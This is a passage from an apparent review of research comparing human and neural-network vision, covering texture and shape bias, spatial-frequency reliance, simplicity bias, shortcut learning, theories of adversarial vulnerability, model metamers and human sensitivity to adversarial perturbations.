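People use scenes as well. Davenport and Potter (2004) showed people pictures very briefly and found that they named objects more accurately in a fitting scene than in an unfitting one. With more time, though, hardly anyone would fail to recognise a cow on a beach. People also use a scene to judge where an object should be and how large. Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues reported in *Humans, but not deep neural networks, often miss giant targets in scenes* (2017) that these expectations can make people miss objects of the wrong size. Someone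 searching a bathroom for a toothbrush, for example, may overlook one that is several times too large. The networks they tested did not make this error, so people are not simply less influenced by context than networks are.

Networks that recognize whole shapes better also seem to depend less on the background. In Doshi's comparison, the anagram score correlated at 0.76 with reliance on the object rather than the background, while shape bias correlated at only 0.32. This does not show that one causes the other, since large and varied training data could improve both.

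### Coarse and fine detail

One can also divide a picture by scale. Low spatial frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, the broad blobs left in a blurred picture. High spatial frequencies are rapid changes, such as thin lines, sharp edges and fine grain. Shape and texture do not correspond neatly to low and high frequencies, because a sharp outline contains high frequencies and a coat with broad stripes contains low ones.

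Yin, Lopes and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), trained and tested networks on ImageNet images that contained only the highest frequencies. These images looked nearly blank to people, yet the networks' accuracy was above 50%, so high frequencies alone carry a lot of information about the class. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed that networks trained on normal images can also use this information. They split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looks much like the original, and a high-frequency part, which looks almost blank. For some images, the network classified the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part incorrectly.

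These examples show what networks can use, but not which frequencies they rely on most. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues tested this in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023). They added noise within one narrow band of frequencies at a time and measured how much it disrupted recognition in 14 people and 76 networks. Noise disrupts recognition only if it falls within the band that the observer uses. People used a band about one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide, with the highest frequency about 4 to 16 times the lowest. Networks are therefore vulnerable to noise that is too fine or too coarse to disrupt human recognition.

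Current vision-language models still favour the coarse structure of an image less than people do. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, combined the low frequencies (coarse structure) of one picture with the high frequencies (fine detail) of another and asked which category best described the result. People chose the low-frequency picture 79.5% of the time. None of the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models tested did so more than 61.0% of the time, and the Gemma-4 models preferred the high-frequency picture. People's answers depend, however, on how large the hybrid appears to them, because it looks like the high-frequency picture from close up and like the low-frequency picture from a distance.

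The same study also put foreground and background in conflict by overlapping two photographs, but this did not test reliance on scenes. People chose the photograph in front 59.5% of the time, and the models did so 51.5% to 56.5% of the time.

Prompts changed the models' use of frequency only moderately. With wording optimised to favour the coarse picture, four models chose it between 57% and 68% of the time. The researchers then trained a few extra input vectors for two models and added them to the image patches, leaving all the weights unchanged. With one set of vectors, InternVL3.5-8B chose the coarse picture 98.8% of the time, and with another it chose the fine one 98.7% of the time. It had originally chosen the coarse picture about 60% of the time, so its original preference was weak evidence of what its weights could extract. Without the added vectors, simple classifiers trained on the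 activations of any layer identified the two pictures at most 72% of the time. The models seem able to compute both answers, but they do not normally represent both in a form that is easy to read out.

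## Why training selects these features and leaves other directions unconstrained

Standard training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on labelled examples. The network can lower this loss by using any property of a picture that helps predict the label, even if people can't see that property or a small perturbation could reverse it. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the highest loss that any allowed perturbation δ can cause on each example. Only this second average depends on how easily a perturbation can alter a feature.

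### One strong cue and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analyzed an artificial task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input contains one strong cue, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and d weak cues, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If η = 3/√d and d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, each weak cue has a mean of only ±0.054, and its sign matches the label about 52% of the time.

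The average of all the weak cues is far more reliable. Its mean is still 3/√d, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero and the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy should therefore rely on the weak cues. But a perturbation that shifts each of them by 6/√d (0.11 in this example) against the label moves the mean to three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong cue is still right 95% of the time, because reversing its sign takes a change of more than 1.

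More training data would not help, because after the shift the weak cues look exactly like those of the other class. A typical attacked input from class +1 has a strong cue of +1 and weak cues that point to −1, just like the 5% of class −1 inputs whose strong cue is wrong. An accurate classifier has to label those class −1 inputs −1, so it mislabels the attacked input. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an error rate of e on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19e. A classifier that is 99% accurate can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%.

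They also proved that when the weak cues are slightly stronger, ordinary training gives a linear classifier over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% on both, because the classifier then uses only the strong cue. On MNIST, an ordinary linear classifier put weight even on pixels weakly related to the label, while an adversarially trained one gave them none. Ordinary training on only the more predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding the other pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness.

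In the model, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. This does not seem to be true of pictures, since people recognise them well. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks score higher than people on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore fragile cues. Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, training with an ordinary loss does not favour it over an equally accurate fragile one.

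### Why the simplest feature wins

When several features predict the label equally well, something other than accuracy must determine which of them a network learns. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In the paper's simplest feature, one class has positive values and the other negative, so one piece is enough. In a more complex feature, the classes occupy five alternating bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

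In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones barely changed it. This was still true with 249 complex features and a hidden layer of 2,000 units. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity and data to do so.

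A similar test used images with an MNIST digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 vehicle in the other, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. Once a network can classify every training image by its digit, the loss is close to zero, and so are the gradients that could lead it to learn vehicle features.

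The preference for simple features can reduce accuracy. In one experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while the complex ones, now with seven bands, were always right. Small networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. Shah and colleagues got the same result across many training settings. They also proved, for a network with one hidden layer, that training on a similar task leaves the weights on a complex feature near their tiny starting values, even if that feature separates the classes by a wider gap than the simple one does.

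A network that relies on one feature is fragile because an attacker has to change only that feature. To fool a classifier that averaged all d features, an attacker would need an L2 perturbation whose size grows like √d, but a perturbation of fixed size fooled the trained networks. On the digit and vehicle pictures, 99.3% of a single perturbation that fooled the network on many images fell on the digits.

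A preference for simple boundaries does not stop a network from relying on weak cues. The classifier in the model of Tsipras and colleagues is fragile because it uses thousands of them. Like Shah's classifier, it is still simple in Shah's sense, because a sum of weak cues needs only one straight boundary.

How far this extends to photographs is less certain. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier studies used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Networks trained on photographs don't ignore complex features altogether. ResNet-50, for instance, sometimes chose the shape in the cue-conflict test.

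### Shortcuts and how easy a feature is to extract

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails when conditions change. In the paper's demonstration, a small fully connected network learned to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training pictures, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other positions.

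Position, shape and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the label, so nothing in the training data showed which rule the researchers had intended. The position rule is also very easy for this kind of network to compute, because it takes only a single weighted sum, with positive weights in two corners and negative weights in the other two. A convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, so it can't take this shortcut.

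Real data also contain shortcuts. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal marker on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar shortcut in rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of maze walls but were smelling the paint. A bigger dataset does not necessarily remove shortcuts, since cows stand on grass in large photo collections too.

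In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. They generated inputs from two hidden features. The "core" feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. They varied the accuracy of the other feature, the "shortcut", and made it easier to extract by multiplying its contribution to the input. Because some reliance on a predictive feature is reasonable, they compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier.

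Networks relied on the shortcut feature more than the best classifier did, and when the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it more than on the more accurate core feature. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature and right 85% of the time, deeper networks were more biased toward it. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it.

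Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks mathematically. In an approximation to a ReLU network, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's strength in the input and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that predicts the class with 90% accuracy has μ = 1.28, and one with 85% accuracy has μ = 1.04. The output should therefore be more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. The theory predicts only the direction of this preference, not its size. In their calculation, the two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so the difference could be very small near that threshold.

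In images, a feature can be more available because it fills more space. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied too much on the circle, even when the square predicted the class better. They also used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. As the background became a better predictor in the training images, accuracy on birds in the wrong scene fell much further than the best classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, or deleting parts of the background or removing its colour, made the network more accurate on those images.

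Networks rely on backgrounds and textures, perhaps partly because these cover many pixels. The same reasoning applies to faint patterns that repeat across a picture, because repetition can make up for low contrast.

### Cropping and texture

The preference for texture might come from the design of convolutional networks or from the pictures they train on. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested the first possibility by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture disagreed, labeled by either shape or texture. The cleanest comparison used large letters made of many copies of a small letter, so shape and texture came from the same alphabet. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it with less data and training. Convolutional networks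 can therefore learn shape when the labels require it.

Random cropping, a standard part of ImageNet training, makes shape less useful. To get more variety from the same photographs, programmers cut out a random rectangle, sometimes as little as 8% of the picture, and enlarge it to full size. A small crop of a dog may show only fur. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, although its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose in the three other networks they tested.

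They then changed the training of a ResNet-50 further, keeping each change as they added the next. The middle columns give the share of all cue-conflict images that the network assigned to the shape's class and to the texture's class.

| Change added to training | Shape bias | Shape's class | Texture's class | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random crops) | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
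| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Random noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations to 75% of pictures, not 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

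The share of shape answers more than tripled, so worse texture recognition cannot explain the whole rise in shape bias. But accuracy on sketches stopped improving after the first few changes, so the later gains in shape bias probably come more from greater reliance on shape over texture than from better shape recognition.

Training networks on tasks other than naming objects, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated, changed shape bias less than these alterations did. Hermann and colleagues suggest that people and networks may differ mainly in their visual input, since people see objects under far more varied conditions than ImageNet shows. But even the best of these networks had a shape bias of only 62%, compared with about 96% for people, so the alterations explain only part of the difference.

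### Two kinds of frequency

Neural networks tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. This tendency, called spectral bias, seems at first to contradict the finding that networks use fine image detail. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with between 5 and 50 cycles over the interval from 0 to 1. The network fitted the slow waves first and the fast ones last, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. Small random changes to the trained weights also damaged the network's fit to the fast waves more than its fit to the slow ones.

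One reason is that quickly oscillating functions have to be steep. The size of a network's weights limits how steep its function can be, and the weights grow only gradually during training. Rahaman and colleagues saw the weights grow as the network fitted faster oscillations.

They found a similar effect on MNIST by adding a wave to the digits' target values. A slow wave made the network worse at the true task, but a fast one hardly affected its best score because the network learned the true labels first.

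Networks can classify photographs from high frequencies that people barely see, and they depend on the frequencies in their training images. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites a finding by Jo and Bengio that filtering those frequencies is enough to make a network perform much worse on test images.

The contradiction disappears because "frequency" has two meanings. It can describe how quickly brightness changes from one position in an image to the next, or how quickly a function's output changes as the whole image changes. For example, a unit that adds up the white squares of a fine checkerboard and subtracts the black ones responds only to the highest image frequencies, but its output is a weighted sum, which doesn't oscillate as the image changes. By contrast, a rule that labels pictures "cat" or "dog" in alternating bands of average brightness depends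 only on the lowest image frequency. Its output switches back and forth as brightness increases, so a network would learn it slowly.

Spectral bias therefore allows a network to learn fine patterns, but it slows the learning of very faint ones. In the earlier cat and dog example, the broad light and dark pattern was twenty times as strong as the checkerboard. For CIFAR-10 images, the class averages are about 1.1 apart in L2 distance along the checkerboard and 22 apart along the broad pattern. A function that separates the classes by the checkerboard has to be twenty times as steep as one that uses the broad pattern, so the network should learn the broad pattern first.

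### When weak features grow faster

Training can select a weak feature if it appears in enough places. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, divided each artificial picture into patches. A few patches contained a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ears, and many contained a weak one that looked like noise. Either feature was enough to identify the class, so a robust network and a fragile one could both fit the data perfectly.

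They followed training in a two-layer convolutional network whose nonlinear function rises like a cube near zero. Let A be the weight on the strong feature, with strength α in each of its patches, and B the weight on the weak feature, with strength β. Early in training, their growth rates are proportional to

A² × (sum of α³ over the strong patches) and B² × (sum of β³ over the weak patches).

In a simulation, each picture had one strong patch with α = 2 and 15 weak patches with β = 1. The cubed strengths sum to 8 for the strong feature and 15 for the weak one, so the weak feature grows faster, although it is half as strong in any one patch. With seven weak patches, by the same formula, the strong feature would grow faster. Growth speeds up with the square of the weight, so an early difference between the weights quickly widens. By the time the network fits the training examples using the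 weak feature, the gradients have nearly vanished, and it has hardly learned the strong feature.

Li and Li proved that ordinary training in this setting gives almost perfect accuracy on test data and almost no robust accuracy. The perturbation that fools the network replaces one class's weak feature with another's. It does not depend on the network's weights, which would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. In simulation, the adversarially trained network also learned the weak feature first, and began to learn the strong one only after about 150 rounds, once the attack had made the weak one useless.

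The theorem's outcome depends largely on its assumption that the weak patches have by far the larger sum of cubes. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Li and Li used filtered images like those of Ilyas and colleagues and also found that ordinary training mainly learned non-robust features. They did not measure the strengths and numbers of the features in real photographs, so their results fit the theory but do not test this assumption.

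### Fragile solutions where robust ones exist

Other theorems involve no faint features. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* studies two-layer ReLU networks trained on a limited number of examples that are nearly at right angles to one another. Each example has length √d, so any two are about 1.4√d apart. A robust network can fit them with one unit per example, using a negative bias to keep each unit at zero for all the other examples. Changing this network's answer takes a perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of √d.

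Training finds a different kind of solution. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent with very small steps fits every example, the weights approach a direction that satisfies the conditions for solving the following problem:

minimise the sum of the squared weights, subject to y × (network output) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The constraint requires a confident score at each training point, but not at nearby points. Keeping the weights small favours units that many examples share, because a separate unit for each example would need its own weights and large bias.

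Such sharing gives an attacker many directions to combine. With m examples, the attacker adds those of one class, subtracts those of the other, and scales the result so that it moves an input by roughly 1/m of an example's length along each of the m directions. In a network that responds to all of these directions, the m small effects add up, as tiny pixel changes do in a weighted sum. The robust network responds to only one direction near each example, so its output barely changes. Because the m movements are at right angles, their combined length is about √d/√m, where √d is the length of an example. With 100 examples, that is about a tenth of an example's length, apart from constant factors.

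In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended this result from training examples to new ones. Their data form k well-separated clusters, each with a single label, and the training set can be much larger than the number of input dimensions, d. They proved that the trained network classifies almost all new points correctly, but a perturbation of length about √(d/k) changes the predicted class of almost all of them. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on nearly every point and on every network that training could reach.

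If the clusters are tight, giving each new point the label of the nearest training example is as accurate as the trained network and far more robust. The weakness therefore comes from the solution that training favours. Extra width doesn't remove the weakness, so a network can have all the parameters that Bubeck and Sellke's law requires and still be fragile.

The conditions are strict, however. Suppose d = 3,072 and the cluster centres are at right angles, which puts them about 78 units apart. If points typically lie about 1 unit from their cluster's centre, the assumption made by Frei and colleagues allows at most nine clusters. If the clusters shrink almost to single points, it allows about 300. With the widest clusters the theorem covers, it allows fewer than two. CIFAR-10 images are also much less neatly separated. In the first paper's experiments, though, the perturbation changed almost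 all answers even with far more examples than the paper's theorem permits.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

Training does not shape the network's response to some input directions at all. In MNIST, for example, the pixels in the extreme corners are always black, with value 0. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel value it multiplies, so the weights on these pixels have zero gradient and keep their random starting values. These weights have no effect on ordinary digits, but they affect the output if someone turns the corners grey.

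*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) analyses the general case, in which the data fill only some of the directions in the input space. In a linear model, training leaves the slope in every unused direction at its initial value. In ReLU networks, the slope in these directions also depends on weights that training cannot change. Theorems about random networks are therefore somewhat relevant to trained ones, because part of a trained network can still be random. Weight decay would gradually shrink these weights, but the analysis does not include it.

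A model can be more sensitive to a direction in which the training data vary slightly than to one in which they don't vary at all. Suppose the data vary in some direction with a small standard deviation σ, and this variation is unrelated to the label. In N training examples, it will still correlate slightly with the label by chance, and the best-fitting linear model will fit that correlation with a weight of roughly 1/(σ√N). For σ = 0.01, the weight is about 10 with 100 examples and about 1 with 10,000. This is one way the decision boundary can tilt, as Tanay and Griffin described. Gradient descent also takes time proportional to 1/σ² to settle the weight, so training may stop well before then. In experiments by He and colleagues, ReLU networks needed much more data than linear ones to become stable in such directions. Adding noise to the training inputs helped, but it can reduce accuracy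 on ordinary data.

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a model of the whole decision boundary based on directions that training leaves unconstrained. They assume that natural images lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. In their model, the boundary quickly moves close to this surface early in training, then slowly develops shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training example on the correct side.

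One can picture natural images as red and blue dots on a sheet of paper, and the network's decision boundary as a thin film that runs almost along the sheet, just above the red dots and just below the blue ones. The distance from a red dot to a blue one along the paper may be long, but a tiny step off the paper crosses the film. In this account, adversarial perturbations are small because the boundary is close everywhere, and they look like noise because they point away from the surface of natural images, not towards another class. Shamir and colleagues report that experiments with artificial and natural images support this account.

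The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this explanation is incomplete. A network trained only on perturbed pictures with consistently wrong labels gave many ordinary pictures their true labels, so the perturbations seem to have carried information about real classes. They should carry none if they only move pictures off the surface. Nakkiran's perturbations, which taught new networks almost nothing, fit the dimpled explanation better.

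The theorems on two-layer networks also show that a network can be fragile without any unused directions. Their perturbations are sums of training examples or cluster centres, so they lie entirely in directions along which the data vary. Whether a direction counts as unused depends, too, on how much of the data's small variation the surface includes. A faint checkerboard that differs slightly between cats and dogs helps to predict the label, but it adds so little variation that a low-dimensional description of the images would leave it out.

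## Direct comparisons with human perception

A network's responses to changes in a picture can differ from a person's in two opposite ways. The network may respond strongly to a change that the person can't see, such as an adversarial perturbation, or barely respond to a change that the person finds obvious, which is called excessive invariance. Reducing one problem doesn't necessarily reduce the other. For example, a network that gave the same answer to every picture would be unaffected by adversarial perturbations, but it would also fail to respond to obvious changes and couldn't recognise anything.

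### How to make a model metamer

In the study of colour, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical because they excite the cells of the eye equally. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to artificial networks. A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural picture, whatever it looks like to people. They made each one in four steps:

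1. Record the layer's activations φ(x) for a photograph x.
2. Start from an image z of random noise.
3. Follow the gradient with respect to the pixels of z to shrink the distance between φ(z) and φ(x), keeping the weights fixed.
4. Keep the result only if the two sets of activations match far better than those of two random photographs, and the network gives both images the same label.

Ilyas and colleagues made their robustified pictures in much the same way, but started from other photographs instead of noise. In a network without feedback, matching one layer also matches every later layer, because later layers are computed only from that layer's output. Earlier layers can still differ, and the pixels can vary more when the matched layer is deeper.

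If a network discards only what people also treat as irrelevant to an object's identity, people should be able to name the object in the network's metamers. This test is lenient because the metamer has to be recognisable but need not look like the original.

Feather's group tested ten image networks. In each experiment, about 20 people chose among 16 categories. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the photographs, and people recognised them easily. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance (about 6%) by the last. Many late metamers looked like noise, although the network gave them the same label as the photograph. Two networks that recognise spoken words showed the same pattern, and their late metamers sounded like noise.

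Networks trained without labels had equally unrecognisable metamers from their late layers, so training with labels does not explain the mismatch. Training on stylised pictures, which reduces texture bias, made no difference either. Adversarial training made these metamers more recognisable, but people still recognised them less well than photographs.

### Each network ignores different things

Other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers generated from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of various networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly the ones that people recognised too. Feather and colleagues concluded that many of a network's invariances are specific to that network and not required by the task. Adversarial perturbations, by contrast, often transfer from one network to another, so networks seem to share more of their sensitivities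 than of their invariances.

People might have private invariances as well. The search for metamers originally needed gradients, which can't be computed for a person, so nobody could generate a metamer for a particular individual. A later method, *MAME*, guides the search with people's perceptual feedback. Feather's group replied that some changes to training or design greatly reduced the models' private invariances, so a recognition system can evidently manage with fewer.

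The starting noise also affects the result, because the search stops once the activations match and need not remove noise that doesn't change them. A metamer matched at a late layer therefore shows that a very strange image can produce the same activations as an ordinary picture, but not that two different ordinary pictures can. When Feather's group added a penalty for rough images, AlexNet's metamers became easier to recognise, though still much harder than photographs.

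Robustness to small perturbations did not reliably predict performance on this test. Two variants of AlexNet were about equally robust, but metamers from the one designed to reduce aliasing were far more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

### Changing the object but not the activations

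In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) produced images that look much more like ordinary pictures. They used invertible networks, which lose no information, so they can be run backwards from the final activations to the pixels. Only some of the final activations are class scores. The others describe the rest of the picture and don't affect the predicted class.

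Researchers combined a network's class scores for one picture with its remaining outputs for another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The image looked like the second picture, but the network classified it exactly as it had classified the first. On both MNIST and ImageNet, they could change the visible content of almost any image this way without changing the activations that determine its class.

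They attributed this partly to the standard loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the evidence available. For example, Shah's networks needed only the digit in each picture, so replacing the car beside it with a truck would hardly have changed their predictions.

### Showing adversarial perturbations to people

Researchers have also tested whether people respond to the patterns that fool networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to an adversarial image, even one resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. The paper attributed much of it to educated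 guesses based on superficial features such as colour, made easier by a short list of possible answers. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance.

Many of those images looked plainly artificial. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) instead used ordinary photographs with perturbations of 32/255 per value, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. To make the perturbations more likely to affect people, they optimised each one against ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input roughly as the eye does. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

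As a control, the group turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The inverted perturbation kept its size and general appearance, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Each participant could do the task for up to three pairs of classes, which gave 91 cases. In 61 of them, the participant was less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment and puts the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

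An upright perturbation might simply cover important parts of the object. Veerabadran's group found some support for this when 50 other people classified the cats and dogs without a time limit. They got 13.5% wrong with upright perturbations and 8.9% wrong with inverted ones. But another test by Elsayed's group is harder to explain that way. People saw pictures that belonged to neither of two classes and had to choose one of the two. For example, they had to label an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" as a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the perturbation's target class more than half the time.

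### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues used a more sensitive design to test smaller perturbations. In each of three experiments, about 390 people compared two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards another class, and participants chose which looked more like a cat. Since the object itself didn't favour either answer, even a slight influence of the perturbation could show up in their choices.

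The limits ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. Averaged over these sizes, people followed the perturbation 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. At 2/255, they followed it on 52% of trials in the experiment with two competing classes. A network not used to make the perturbations followed them on 85.3%.

In that experiment, people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which class the question named, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture cannot explain their choices. The perturbations therefore carried a little information that people could use, which fits the proposal by Springer and colleagues that many fragile features are small pieces of visible things. But the effect is far too weak to count as fooling people. In a separate test with single pictures, people made relatively few mistakes even with perturbations of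 16/255.

Some networks' perturbations also influenced people more than others did. When people compared a picture perturbed by a convolutional network with one perturbed by a transformer, they judged the transformer's to be more like the target class on roughly 61% of trials. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely.

### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks had much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used versions of ResNet-50 to perturb photographs of animals, then showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to pick one of nine categories. At an L2 norm of 30, the largest in the main comparison, perturbations from the most effective adversarially trained network caused about 90% of people's answers to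 differ from the original animal. When the perturbation aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had little effect.

An L2 perturbation of size 30 is large. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, it changes each pixel value by about 20/255, and two random ImageNet pictures are typically only about 130 apart. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, had already pointed out that a limit above 20 makes it trivial to fool people by pasting in a small picture of the target object. A person who answers "bird" after a perturbation paints a recognisable bird onto a dog has not made the same kind of mistake as a network that labels an unchanged-looking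 picture "ostrich".

Gaziv and colleagues compared their method with blending in a photograph of the target category, which hardly influenced people at these perturbation sizes. But blending spreads the change over the whole picture, so it is a weaker baseline than pasting in a small object. Better evidence is that, by the group's measure, people began to choose the target category more than 10% of the time at an L2 size of only about 9, where pasting is much harder. Human perception therefore has sensitive directions that random noise would almost never follow, but the change along them must be visible to alter most answers.

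### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

People might give the same answer about a picture even if small perturbations change how neurons in their visual system respond. Guo and colleagues looked for such neural changes in a monkey by recording from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that supports object recognition. They trained a network to predict each site's response, used the network's gradients to find perturbations, showed the perturbed pictures to the monkey and retrained the network on the new recordings. They repeated this over six days.

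To compare neurons with artificial units, sensitivity was measured as the change in each one's response divided by the typical variation in its response to ordinary pictures. The monkey's neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. This second difference may be larger than measured, because the attacks on the networks used exact gradients, while those on the monkey relied on an imperfect model.

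Very small perturbations had strong effects on individual sites. On average, a perturbation with an L2 size of about 4, or less than 3/255 per value if spread evenly, was enough to make a site respond to pictures of its least preferred category as strongly as to pictures of its favourite. At a size of 10, the response averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures of the favourite category. The perturbed pictures usually did not look like the favourite category.

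Guo's group saw two possible explanations for the contrast with stable human perception. Perception may be less stable than people assume, or the brain may correct errors by combining many neurons. Gaziv's later results partly support the first explanation, mostly for larger changes. The second remains plausible because each perturbation in the monkey experiment targeted a single site. Changing what an animal sees would presumably require changing the activity of many neurons in a coordinated way, and an attack on one neuron might barely affect the others.

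### Agreement on individual errors

People and networks can also be compared without any adversarial search, by checking whether they fail on the same pictures. Equal accuracy doesn't imply this, since two observers with the same score may find different pictures difficult. Error consistency measures how often they are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

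Suppose two observers each classify 80% of pictures correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If instead half of each observer's errors fall on the same pictures, they agree on 80% of pictures, and κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. κ ignores which wrong answer each observer gave.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos et al., 2021) introduced a widely used benchmark of 17 experiments with distorted photographs, silhouettes, sketches and other unusual pictures. By then, the best networks matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of these pictures, but they still made different errors from people. Networks of very different kinds agreed more with one another than with people.

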